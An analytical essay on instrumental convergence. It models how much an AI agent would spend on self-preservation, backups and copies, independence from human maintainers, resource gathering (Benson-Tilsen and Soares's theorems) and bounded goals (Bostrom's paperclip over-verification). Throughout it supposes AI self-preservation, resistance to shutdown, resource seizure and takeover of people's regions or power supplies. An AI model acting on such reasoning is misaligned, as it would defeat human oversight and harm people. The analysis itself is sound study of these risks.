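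The speed at which the share falls as the agent grows is much less certain. On the curve 1 − e^(−x/h), protection approaches certainty faster. With a threat of 1, the best spending is then 4.6 units out of 100 and 9.2 out of 10,000, which is less than a tenth of a percent. When threat and budget are both 100, the share is 44 percent, close to the earlier figure. If the threat grows in proportion to the budget, perhaps because a larger agent has more machines to guard, the share doesn't fall. On the earlier curve, an agent with 100 units and a threat of 1 and an agent with 10,000 units and a threat of 100 both spend 9 percent.

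The original curve also implies that an agent which spends nothing on protection is certain to fail. Few agents are in that position. Let d be the chance that the danger arrives at all. The best spending becomes

x = √(d(h² + hR)) − h,

or zero if this is negative. With a threat of 1 and a 1 percent chance that it arrives, the agent with 100 units spends 0.005 of a unit, which is practically nothing. The agent with 10,000 units spends 9. Here the richer agent devotes the larger share to protection, 0.09 percent against 0.005 percent, because the poorer one has too little at stake to bother. So the claim that self-preservation takes a shrinking share of a growing budget is true for a serious, fixed threat and can be false for a remote one.

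### Copies, backups and successors

Bostrom doubted that a software agent need care much about any particular body or running copy because, unlike a person, it can leave an exact duplicate to carry on with its projects. The quantity d can represent this too, as the fraction of the output that would be lost if the agent failed. Suppose that the danger is certain to arrive, but that if the agent fails, a successor takes over its remaining resources and produces 90 percent as much, so only a tenth of the output is at risk. The agent with 100 units and a threat of 1 should then spend 2.2 units on protecting itself instead of 9. If the successor is 99 percent as good, the agent should spend almost nothing, even if it cares a great deal about its goal.

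Whether copies reduce an agent's interest in survival depends on what its goal counts. A chess robot might value only the games that the original machine plays, in which case a duplicate's games would not count. Omohundro gives another reason copies don't end the interest in survival. Losing one copy is less catastrophic when there are many, but each copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. In the model, that doubt is part of the gap between what the agent would produce and what it expects its successor to produce. The gap could be small for an exact duplicate and large for a retrained version.

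Mark Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, thinks self-copying is more dangerous than it looks. Hardware fails and no agent has a perfect picture of the world, so two copies in different data centres will receive different information and may disagree. Each might conclude that the other has been damaged. The original could build in a switch to shut the copy down, but this helps only if the original is the one still working properly.

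In a comment on Neyer's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that he might not fully trust copies of himself, but he would trust them far more than he trusts the rest of the world. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested that three copies could settle disputes by majority vote. He also objected that the essay's agent is too frightened to copy itself but willing to rely on humans whose goals are entirely different. Aaro Salosensaari partly agreed with Neyer. He wrote that an agent that distrusts full copies might create limited helpers whose goals it can check, but that this resembles the problem people have in checking an AI's goals, which nobody has found easy.

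Neyer's worry applies mostly to running copies. A stored backup makes no decisions, so it can't develop a different opinion, and an agent can compare it with the original file to check for changes. Such backups probably take fewer resources than any other protection available to software. Running copies give more protection because they can take over at once, but the agent must also spend effort keeping them in agreement.

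More copies also stop helping once the remaining danger is one they all share. Suppose that each copy has a separate 10 percent chance of failing, and that there is a 1 percent chance of an event that stops all of them, such as the collapse of the only company that makes their chips. With one copy, the chance of total loss is 10.9 percent. A second copy reduces it to 2 percent and a third to 1.1 percent. No number of further copies would bring it below 1 percent. To do that, the agent would have to reduce the shared risk, for example by depending less on that one company.

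### Power, chips and the people who supply them

To stay in operation, an agent has to replace the machines it runs on as they wear out. An agent that refuses a shutdown command in a test still has no way to do this. If processors last five years, an agent has to replace a fifth of them every year on average, and an agent with ten times as many processors has ten times as many to replace. This upkeep therefore takes roughly the same share of a large agent's resources as of a small one's, and it recurs for as long as the agent runs.

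People currently do the work of keeping AI agents running. Neyer's essay argues against a formal model in which an agent knows the whole state of the universe, exists apart from its resources and owns resources that never decay. Such an agent has no upkeep. A real one would need processors, memory, cooling pumps, cables and a power station, and it might not know exactly which people and companies it relied on to get them. If it underestimated what it relied on, it could destroy something it needed, whereas overestimating would only leave some resources unused. Neyer concludes that an agent might be very gentle with its surroundings for its own sake, and that supporting the people it depends on could itself be a convergent sub-goal.

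Neyer also argues that an agent with a working human supply chain would have to spend an enormous amount to replace it, and would take new risks by doing so. People repair themselves, produce more people and run on about 90 watts, and the same person can unplug a fibre-optic cable or debug a neural network. While working on data-centre reliability at Google, he found it very hard to get a robot to reseat optical cables reliably.

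Others have used the same dependence on humans to criticise scenarios of sudden extinction. AI Impacts, a research group, observes that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too, since humans run the power stations. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, a report by the think tank RAND lists the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to threaten humanity with extinction.

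Ngo agreed that Neyer had a good argument against suddenly killing humans, but not against gradually replacing them. He wrote that human labour is cheap now but won't always be the cheapest option, and that replacing it would also take decisions out of human hands. He also noted that many rulers got cheap labour by enslaving people instead of treating them gently. Hobson thought the AI would rely on human-made chips at first but would soon fix that weakness. He thought its robots would be good enough even if they took ten times as long as people on each task, provided they were reliable and could build more robots.

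Much of the dispute is therefore about how long AI systems will depend on humans. In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, with their machines and infrastructure, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, they would need robots to maintain the power system and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips and build new power sources. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

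Cotra and Lee debate that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10 percent chance of coming true within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Much of his case is about repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out is not much use, however good its software. Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

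Cotra answers that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI systems on these tasks, because chip production is already a bottleneck. A sufficiently capable system could also learn an unfamiliar job by reading, trying it badly and improving. She suspects that humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. Robots may not be the only route, since a very intelligent system might develop small self-replicating machines closer to biology. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests an even faster path, in which robots building robots might create the necessary infrastructure in around a year. Chip factories would be the main difficulty, and the infrastructure would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy.

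Lee's examples of slow progress are a good reason to doubt the shortest of these estimates. Six years before the debate, he visited a company with working delivery robots and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. His argument is weaker about the far future, and he concedes that enough intelligent AI would probably find a solution.

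How much the agent would spend depends on who pays for the automation. If Cotra is right, companies will automate mines, factories and power stations to make money, and an agent could become independent of people while spending very little. If Lee is right, an agent that wanted independence soon would have to finance much of a new industrial economy. The resource balance principle implies that it would spend first on cheaper protection, such as paying its electricity bills and keeping spare parts. The agent could also wait. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes this point about an AI that has already taken control, which would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

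An AI agent could need people's work without leaving them in charge. Lee expects that AI could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do all the work, if those people were willing. He hopes they wouldn't be. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks that thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. An agent that depends on people has a strong reason to keep enough of them alive and working. Neyer's gentler conclusion follows only if looking after people also takes fewer resources than other ways of securing their work.

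### How organisms and states divide their resources

Animals face a similar problem, because their energy is limited and they can't reproduce with the energy they use to repair their bodies. The biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed in 1977 that this explains why animals age. According to his disposable soma theory ("soma" means the body, as distinct from the cells that pass on its genes), natural selection favours less repair than the body would need to last indefinitely. *Why do we age?* (Kirkwood and Austad, 2000) gives the example of wild mice. More than 90 percent of them die in their first year, so energy used to make mice able to live longer than that benefits at most one in ten.

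In both the theory and the model, spending on survival should stop well short of the maximum. Offspring also resemble successors with the same goal, because the genes continue after the body dies. But in the model, a greater threat makes the agent spend more on protection, while in the theory, a mouse in greater danger from cold and predators has less reason to maintain its body. Repairing cells doesn't keep the mouse from freezing, and it helps only later, if the mouse is still alive. An AI agent could be in the same position. If its operators will replace it in six months whatever it does, it gains nothing by buying parts that would keep it running for ten years.

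*Human energy requirements*, a 2004 joint report by two United Nations agencies and the United Nations University, puts basal metabolism, the energy a body uses at complete rest, at 45 to 70 percent of an adult's daily total. Many people therefore spend more than half their energy on staying alive. The half-budget ceiling doesn't apply to them because their chance of surviving the year doesn't fall gradually as their energy supply does. Below some level the body dies, as in the example where 59 units achieved nothing. Part of this energy also runs the brain, which does the person's work as well as keeping the person alive, so that part is no more purely self-preservation than the chess agent's nightly copy of its files. If a computer uses most of its electricity whether or not it has anything to do, its upkeep could take a similarly large share.

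States come closer to the model in one respect, because they choose their defence budgets deliberately. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (2025), put military spending at 2.5 percent of the world's economic output. Ukraine, which was fighting an invasion, spent 34 percent of its output, the highest share of any country. Such a wide range is roughly what one would expect if spending depends on the threat. Ukraine's figure is also close to the 41 percent in the table for a threat as large as the budget, but this is partly coincidence, because Ukraine also received foreign weapons and its government could borrow and accept aid to pay for everything else.

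Wealth is a harder test of the model. If every country faced the same threat, the largest economies should devote the smallest shares to defence. The United States has the largest economy by the usual measure, yet it spent 3.4 percent of it on defence, more than the world average. That figure isn't a pure measure of self-preservation, because American forces also protect allies and pursue aims abroad. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still a state. Under the basic survival curve, an agent that spends nothing can't survive, but it can under the version in which danger may never arrive.

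Neither version allows for rivals that respond. When one state buys more weapons, its neighbours may do the same, and it then needs even more to be as safe as before. Processors, by contrast, wear out at the same rate no matter how many spares an agent has bought.

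## When gathering resources pays for itself

Gathering resources can bring back more than it takes. The chess agent's extra hardware, for example, returned 300 units for the 200 it took. A lock on a power socket, by contrast, only protects what the agent already has, so the agent has little reason to keep buying locks once the danger is small.

If gathering resources brings a high enough return, the proceeds of one round can fund the next. Edge's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an essay that discusses self-replicating machines, gives the example of solar cells. Its author estimates that humanity uses about 13 trillion watts, which solar cells could supply from less than 0.2% of Earth's land. That would mean buying an enormous number of cells, but the author considers it affordable if the cells make more cells.

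In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of an agent that can gather resources in this way, the same model that Neyer's essay criticises. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and they wanted to state Omohundro's informal argument mathematically. They admit that their theorems aren't difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. The proofs are useful mainly because they specify when an agent would leave part of the world alone.

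### Regions, resources and lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a finite number of regions, which might include the asteroid belt and the part of Earth where people live. Each region has a state. At each time step, the agent divides its pool of resources between the regions, then acts in all of them at once. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and each action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent can always do nothing, which takes no resources.

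Machines and techniques count as resources here, as do energy and matter, because the agent can't take some actions without them. One can represent space travel by making all the agent's actions in a distant region useless until it has gathered and spent the resources the journey requires.

The agent's score is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's state when it halts. It picks the sequence of actions that leads to the highest score. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally. It may still act there, but only to get resources that it can use in other regions.

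A "free lunch" is a series of actions in one region that needs no resources from outside, never leaves the agent with less than it had, and at some point gives it something new. A "cheap lunch" is the same except that the agent must put in some resources, which it gets back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later produce more than that.

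Their definition is narrower than the example. It requires every action to return at least what the agent put in, so panels that repay their energy ten steps later qualify only if all ten steps count as one. The definition doesn't account for this delay, which may matter a great deal to an agent with a deadline.

### What the theorems prove

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region and has a best plan for the universe as a whole. If the region offers a cheap lunch that borrows only resources the plan doesn't need elsewhere, then at least one best plan includes gathering something in that region (Theorem 1). Extra resources can't lower the agent's score, since it can always leave them unused. A free lunch borrows nothing, so it is compatible with any plan, and the conclusion holds whatever the agent's goals are, as long as it is indifferent to the region.

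Under Theorem 1, the agent might do equally well by staying out of the region. Theorem 2 rules this out when the region's resources are useful. If a cheap lunch there would supply what the agent needs to beat the best score it could get from all the other regions without those resources, every best plan gathers something in the region.

Theorem 3 covers agents that do care about the region. Suppose the agent could score 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them, a gain of 30. If the region's best possible state is worth only 20 more to the agent than its worst, every best plan still gathers some resources there. If it is worth 50 more, the agent may stay out. So caring about a region can protect it only if the agent has at least as much at stake there as it could gain elsewhere.

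All three theorems are about whether the agent gathers any resources, and none of them gives an amount. An agent that gathered one useful resource and then stopped would satisfy them.

### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world, the Bit Universe, to show how much an agent might take. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). In each time step, the agent can burn one bit in each region. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much it cares about each region.

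Suppose the agent gives one region zero weight and cares about all the others, which together contain at least *m* 0s. Every optimal plan then burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the zero-weight region.

The proof takes a supposedly best plan that leaves two bits there unburned, and improves it. If a 0 remains anywhere else, the agent can burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned some bit it cared about, because the neglected region supplied energy for at most *m* − 2 conversions. It could have burned one of the two leftover bits instead and, if necessary, used the other to turn the rescued bit into a 1. The score goes up either way, so the plan wasn't the best. (A single bit can survive because a spare 0 elsewhere may supply the same unit of energy.)

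An example with made-up numbers shows what happens when the agent does care about the region where people live. There are two regions of four bits each. The agent's home region starts with four 0s, and each 1 there is worth one point. People live in the other region and want it to stay exactly as it is, with two 1s and two 0s. Using only its home region, the agent would have to burn two bits to convert the other two, for a score of 2. With four units of energy from the people's region, it could convert all four bits at home. Its choice depends on the value *w* it gives to each 1 in the people's region.

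| Value of *w* | What the agent does in the people's region | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Burns all four bits | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Keeps the 1s and burns the 0s | 3 + 2*w* |
| Above 1 | Keeps the 1s and turns the 0s into 1s | 1 + 4*w* |

The people's energy is worth 2 extra points at home, and the difference between the best and worst states of their region is 4*w*, so the condition in Theorem 3 holds when *w* is below 0.5. Above 0.5 the theorem no longer applies. The agent then spares the 1s but keeps burning the 0s until *w* reaches 1. Above 1 it rearranges the region to suit itself, so the people don't get what they want at any value of *w*.

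Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent won't leave the region alone, whatever its values are. They argue that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, so an agent that pushes the world to an extreme is unlikely to satisfy them. The argument depends heavily on that independence, because if the people in the example had wanted four 1s, an agent with *w* above 1 would have given them that.

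Burning a bit takes no energy, so the agent in the first row uses up all of someone else's region without spending any of the resources it already had.

### Plenty elsewhere, and trade

An agent might leave people alone if it could find plenty of resources elsewhere. The mathematical physicist Tipler (2015) predicted this in *AI's Will Save Us All*. He argued that people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AI systems will have the whole universe to expand into. He wrote that these systems will leave Earth and never look back, much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley.

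But humanity never gave up the Rift Valley, and millions of people live there today. Tipler also suggests that AI systems might take the Moon or Mars apart. If they would do that, abundance elsewhere can't be what stops them from taking Earth apart. People seem to be safe in his account mainly because he expects AI systems to have a non-violent, scientific attitude, which is a prediction about their goals.

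Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can gather resources both in space and on Earth. They say it would leave Earth alone only if Earth's resources weren't worth what it would take to get them, however much there is elsewhere. They find this implausible because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things.

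These figures come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), which examines whether tiny self-copying machines could consume the biosphere. Freitas calculates the chemical figure by assuming about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre of land and about 10 million joules per kilogram. His figure for sunlight is an upper estimate for an eight-hour day with no clouds.

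On these figures, burning all the plants and animals on a plot of land would give the agent about as much energy as ten sunny days there, and it could burn them only once. Their energy would be a poor reason to destroy them, unless the agent was in a great hurry. Freitas points out that living matter also supplies carbon, which his machines would need. Clearing the ground for solar panels would be a more lasting reason.

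The reply to Tipler seems right, but the agent in the model can act in every region at every step. A real agent with a limited number of robots would have to choose where to send them first, and it might choose the asteroid belt, since only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light reaches Earth. But AI systems will start out on Earth, where the resources are closest and the factories already exist. If anything, abundance in space gives them less reason to use Earth's resources later, after they have used them to get there.

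People might also be worth more to an agent as trading partners. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this view to J. Storrs Hall, who expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically to gain from trade. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall adds that people have become better because they have become smarter, and he expects the same of machines.

Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, restates an argument for cooperation that he first made in 2008. He thinks any agent with enough foresight will realise that it can ignore everyone else's interests only until they attack it. He reports the counterargument that a powerful enough AI needn't fear attack. He replies that many diverse agents do better than one immense agent, so cooperation should win eventually whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. But he concedes that a badly designed system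 could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets both for the energy of making one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

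The AI saves 10 joules by trading. But the person used 10,000 joules to make that video, and the AI could have made 500 videos with the same energy. Trade is therefore better for the AI only if seizing the energy would use up nearly all of it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's more general model, the agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would. They think we can reasonably expect trade to bring in more only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

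Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues more optimistically that surprisingly weak conditions would be enough to keep an acquisitive superintelligence from taking everything. He draws on economic ideas about how people have restrained powerful rulers. One is "all-encompassing interest", which is roughly the idea that a ruler with a lasting stake in everything people produce does better by leaving them enough to go on producing. For example, an agent that could take 100 units once or 40 units every year would prefer the yearly 40 if it planned to be around for at least three years.

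This is a good objection to the idea that a patient agent would plunder, but it holds only while people produce more for the agent than it could get by using the same land and energy without them. Even an agent that refrains from taking everything may take a great deal.

### Which assumption carries the conclusion

In the model, the agent always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient, and that they can't say when an agent with limited foresight would start to behave the same way. But they expect a powerful but imperfect agent to strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

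Extra resources are also never a burden in the model. Neyer objects that a real agent has to monitor and maintain everything it owns. He imagines a sensor in a distant region breaking after a few weeks, which leads the agent to plan a huge mining operation around an empty hole.

The model also handles the agent's own death poorly, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. One can add a rule that the agent's actions have no further effect once certain regions enter certain states, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such fixes somewhat ad hoc. The model includes opponents only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions, and the agent can predict those responses.

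Adding these things would mostly change how many cheap lunches there are. If people fought back, or a mine needed constant repairs, taking the resources might use up more than it brought in, so it would not be a cheap lunch. Theorem 2 would still be true but would apply less often.

The treatment of time matters more, because it determines whether even a guaranteed surplus is worth collecting. Only the final state counts, and the agent can take any number of steps to reach it. The proof for the Bit Universe relies on these assumptions, since it involves improving a plan by adding steps at the end.

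Suppose the agent in the example gives the people's region no weight but must stop after three steps. It has to spend the first step getting energy, and it can then convert only one bit per region in each step, so it can make at most two 1s at home. It can power both conversions by burning its other two home bits, so it gains nothing by touching the people's region. With five steps it could convert all four home bits, but it would need all the energy in the people's region to do so. The agent could take that energy in both cases, but with three steps it has no time to use it.

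So the conclusion that the agent will collect every available surplus depends mainly on the assumption that delay has no downside. Soares no longer assumes this. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author expect a superintelligence to prefer faster plans when all else is equal, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a hundred years.

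### How long to keep reinvesting

Economists have a standard way to include time in such problems. *Optimal Control* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes an economy that can either consume its output or invest it. A planner chooses how much to consume at each moment, and later consumption counts for less. A simpler model, invented here as an illustration, can show the effect of an agent's time horizon.

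An agent starts with 100 units of resources, which yield new units at a rate *r* of 10 percent a year. It can add the yield to its resources, so that they yield more, or use it to make something it values, such as mathematical proofs, at one proof per unit. The agent can't turn the original resources into proofs, just as it can't turn a chip factory into proofs except by running it. It wants as many proofs as possible within *T* years and doesn't care when it gets them.

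If the agent uses one unit of yield as soon as it arrives, with *s* years remaining, it gets one proof. If it reinvests the unit and uses everything that unit later yields, it gets *rs* proofs by the end. Reinvesting is better when *rs* is more than 1, which means that more than 1/*r* years remain. (The agent could also reinvest some of the later yield, which only strengthens the case for reinvesting.) The agent should therefore reinvest everything until 1/*r* years before the end, and nothing after that. At 10 percent a year, it should stop reinvesting 10 years before the end.

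If *T* is at least 1/*r*, the total number of proofs is 100 × e^(*rT* − 1), with growth compounding continuously.

| Horizon | Years of pure accumulation | Proofs in total | Proofs if it never reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 years | 10 | 272 | 200 |
| 50 years | 40 | 5,460 | 500 |
| 100 years | 90 | about 810,000 | 1,000 |

The agents with horizons of 10 and 100 years have the same goal, ability and starting resources, but the first never gathers more resources and the second does nothing else for its first 90 years. Someone who watched the second agent during that time would see no proofs and might reasonably conclude that it cared only about growth.

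Even for this agent, the share depends on whether one counts time or resources. It spends 90 percent of its time accumulating, but its resources are so much larger in the last decade that about half of all the units it ever receives go to proofs. The accumulation is a large net gain, since the agent ends up with about 800 times as many proofs as it would have had without it.

The agent puts either all of its resources into growth or none, because the thousandth unit of yield is as useful for making proofs as the first. If reinvesting is better for one unit, it is better for all of them. Protection usually has diminishing returns, so the agent invests in it only up to a point.

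Whether a horizon is long depends on how quickly resources grow. Freitas cites a calculation that a molecular factory, if anyone could build one, might make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate 1/*r* is less than half an hour, so an agent with a horizon of one day would spend nearly the whole day reinvesting. In practice, shortages of other resources or excess heat would limit growth. Machines that consume the biosphere faster give off more heat, and Freitas estimates that machines slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would take around 20 months to consume it.

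The result for the 10-year horizon also depends on the assumption that the agent can't use up its original resources. Suppose the resources were money and each proof cost one unit. The agent could let its 100 units grow for ten years and buy 272 proofs on the last day. It would get only 200 if it spent the yield as it came and the original 100 at the end. An agent with a short horizon may therefore have good reason to save money it can spend later, even if it has no reason to build a factory.

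If the agent has a 5 percent chance each year of stopping for good, it should switch to proofs about 14 years before the end of a 100-year horizon, instead of the 10 years that would be best without that risk. It would still reinvest for the first 86 years, although it has only about a 1.3 percent chance of lasting that long. In the rare cases where it lasted, it would produce so much that the expected total is about 7,400 proofs, compared with 199 if it made proofs from the start. If the yearly risk were as high as the growth rate, reinvesting would never be worthwhile, however long the horizon.

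Few people would accept that gamble, partly because each addition to what they have matters less to them than the one before. Suppose the agent is like this too, so that doubling its proofs in a year always adds the same value, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Suppose also that it faces no danger and can use up its original resources. It then does best to use its resources at a yearly rate of one divided by the number of years left. With 100 years left, it uses 1 percent of its resources a year, which is a tenth of the yield, and reinvests the rest of the yield. With 20 years left, it reinvests half the yield, and with 10 years left, none. The time left still makes a large difference, but the agent's behavior now changes gradually instead of jumping from one extreme to the other.

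A long horizon leads to much less accumulation if resources become less productive as they pile up. Economists usually assume that they do, since a tenth computer helps one mathematician less than the first. QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Model*, a lecture on a standard growth model, covers what economists call the turnpike property. In such an economy, a planner with a long horizon builds up to a certain level of capital and stays near it most of the time, investing little more than it takes to replace what wears out.

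## Goals that can be met with few resources

In the growth model, the planner stops adding capital because more of it would bring in too little. An agent can also stop acquiring resources because its goal doesn't require more. A goal is bounded if a limited quantity of resources can meet it fully. For example, someone who wants a cup of tea needs only one kettle, and more kettles wouldn't improve the tea. Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that a very capable agent with a bounded goal might still gather more resources than it needs.

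### What can limit spending

The simplest kind of limited goal is one that a fixed quantity satisfies. Suppose an agent wants a million paperclips, and making them takes 200 units of resources. If it starts with 50 units, it has reason to gather another 150. If it starts with 1,000, it needs no more and uses 20 percent of what it has. With a million units, it would still use 200, or 0.02 percent. But a limited goal can still take a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. A single proof or disproof would be enough, yet the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to find it.

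A deadline rules out investments that can't pay off in time, as it did for the agent in the investment model that had only ten years to make proofs. An agent that must have its paperclips ready by five o'clock gains nothing by starting a factory that will open next month. A deadline therefore usually limits how much an agent gathers, but the agent may still use a large share of what it has, just as a student with an exam tomorrow may revise for every waking hour.

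A goal can also have diminishing returns, but these limit the resources an agent puts into it only if the agent values another use for them. Suppose an agent values its first million paperclips at 1, the second million at 1/2, the third at 1/4 and so on, and each million takes 100 units of resources. If it could always get 0.01 of value by using 100 units elsewhere, it stops after seven million, because the eighth is worth only about 0.008. It uses 700 units, which is 70 percent of a supply of 1,000 units and 0.07 percent of a supply of a million. If the units have no other use, the agent never stops, since even the hundredth million is worth something.

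Bostrom made a similar point in his 2012 paper, using a scenario in which expanding by probe takes very few resources. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet would keep gathering material to improve and defend it, although each improvement would matter less than the last. Caring less about the distant future would not necessarily make the agent stop. It would give little weight today to the resources gained from a probe launched in 100 million years, but it would also give little weight to the resources used to launch it.

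Competing goals limit how many resources an agent gathers when gathering them would damage something else it values, which was Thorstad's point about the bank. An agent that cares about a forest won't clear it to build a paperclip factory. It may buy more expensive land elsewhere, but then it ends up with fewer resources and spends a larger share of what it had on getting them.

### A million paperclips and no more

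Bostrom's 2012 paper has a footnote about an agent that wants 32 paperclips, and *Superintelligence* develops the idea. The AI in the book maximises expected utility and is so far ahead of everyone else that nobody can stop it.

An AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips keeps going after it has made a million. It can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, because its senses or memories might be faulty, and each extra paperclip makes a shortfall slightly less likely. Its designers might therefore ask for exactly a million, so that extra ones would spoil the result. The AI then stops at a million, but it keeps recounting the paperclips and inspecting each one for defects. It also builds more and more computing hardware to work out whether it has failed in some way it overlooked, or even hallucinated the whole thing. Asking for any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000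 doesn't help either, because the AI is more likely to hit the wider target but still can't be certain that it has.

*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the over-verification problem. An agent that wanted only an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex would still have a reason to turn the Earth into computers to check that its purchases weren't fakes.

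In a made-up example, success is worth 1 to the AI and failure is worth 0. After making the paperclips, the AI has a million units of resources left and is 99.99 percent sure that it succeeded. Using all of them would make it 99.999 percent sure, which would raise its expected value by 0.00009. If leftover units are worth nothing to it, it would use them all for that gain, however many it had. This agent would therefore devote nearly all its resources to a sub-goal that barely matters to it.

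If each leftover unit is worth more than about one eleven-billionth of the value of success, keeping the million units is better than using them on that last improvement.

In the next illustration, the AI can stop checking partway. It begins 99 percent sure, and each round of checks removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. It runs another round only if the gain is worth more than the units the round uses.

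| Value of one spare unit, compared with success | Total spent if every round takes 100 units | Total spent if each round takes ten times the last |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 200 | 100 |
| One billionth | 500 | 11,100 |
| One trillionth | 800 | 111,100 |
| Nothing | Everything | Everything |

If every round takes 100 units, the AI uses only 300 more each time spare units become a thousand times less valuable. If the rounds become harder, placing a small value on spare units restrains it less. But in both columns it uses everything only when a spare unit is worth exactly nothing. In Bostrom's footnote, which includes this condition, the agent with 32 paperclips would keep acquiring resources "if there were no relevant cost" to it.

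### What would make the agent stop

According to the forum post, people don't behave like this, partly because they have other things to do with the time they would spend recounting paperclips. Having other goals would also stop an agent from checking forever, but it might not stop the agent from gathering resources. Suppose an agent has ten bounded goals and one open-ended goal. It won't waste resources on endless recounts because it can always use them for the open-ended goal, and for the same reason it will want more.

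Designers could instead make the agent dislike using any resources. Based on the table, a slight dislike would probably be enough to end the recounting. It would have much less effect when the agent needs the resources to succeed in the first place. If taking over a city's power supply would raise the chance of success from 50 to 99 percent, the takeover is worth 0.49 to the agent, thousands of times as much as the last improvement in certainty, so a dislike just strong enough to end the recounting won't prevent it. A slight dislike therefore answers Bostrom's argument about the paperclips, but it doesn't make bounded goals safe in general, because some of them are hard to achieve.

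Bostrom makes an exception for goals that penalise plans with excessively wide-ranging effects. He says it is much easier to convince oneself that one has found a solution to the problem than to find one, though he doesn't claim that no solution exists. A concern for side effects would easily outweigh the value of a thousandth recount. But it covers only the effects that the agent takes into account, so an agent that avoids covering the land with computers might put them in the sea.

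An agent's goal may itself also give it a reason to stop. In the forum post's example, an agent wants exactly ten million paperclips every year. If it seized the Earth's resources to recheck this year's total, it might set off a geological disaster, provoke people into resisting or enrage an omnipotent Creator, if one exists. According to the post, each of these is unlikely but still more likely than a mistake that thousands of recounts have missed, and any of them could interfere with next year's paperclips. If the seizure had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining next year's production and the remaining doubt about this year's was one in a billion, the agent should not seize the resources. This is a good objection to a sudden seizure, but it is weaker if the agent can gather resources slowly and quietly, or if having more of them would also make next year's production safer.

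According to Bostrom, an AI with modest goals might hold back because it suspects that it is living in a computer simulation. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can largely ignore this possibility, because it could make far more of them in the real universe than in a simulated one. But an AI that wants only 45 virtual paperclips could get them just as well in a simulation. It might therefore cooperate with people in case whoever runs the simulation rewards cooperation, even if it could do slightly better by taking over the world.

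Bostrom also discusses using steep diminishing returns deliberately. Designers would make an AI value secret codes and give it the codes one at a time. The first code would provide 99 percent of the AI's maximum possible utility, the second 99 percent of what remained, and so on. An AI that expects the next code soon has little to gain from a long-term plan that puts that code at risk. His main doubt is that if the AI thinks its operators may withhold the codes, seizing them could seem safer.

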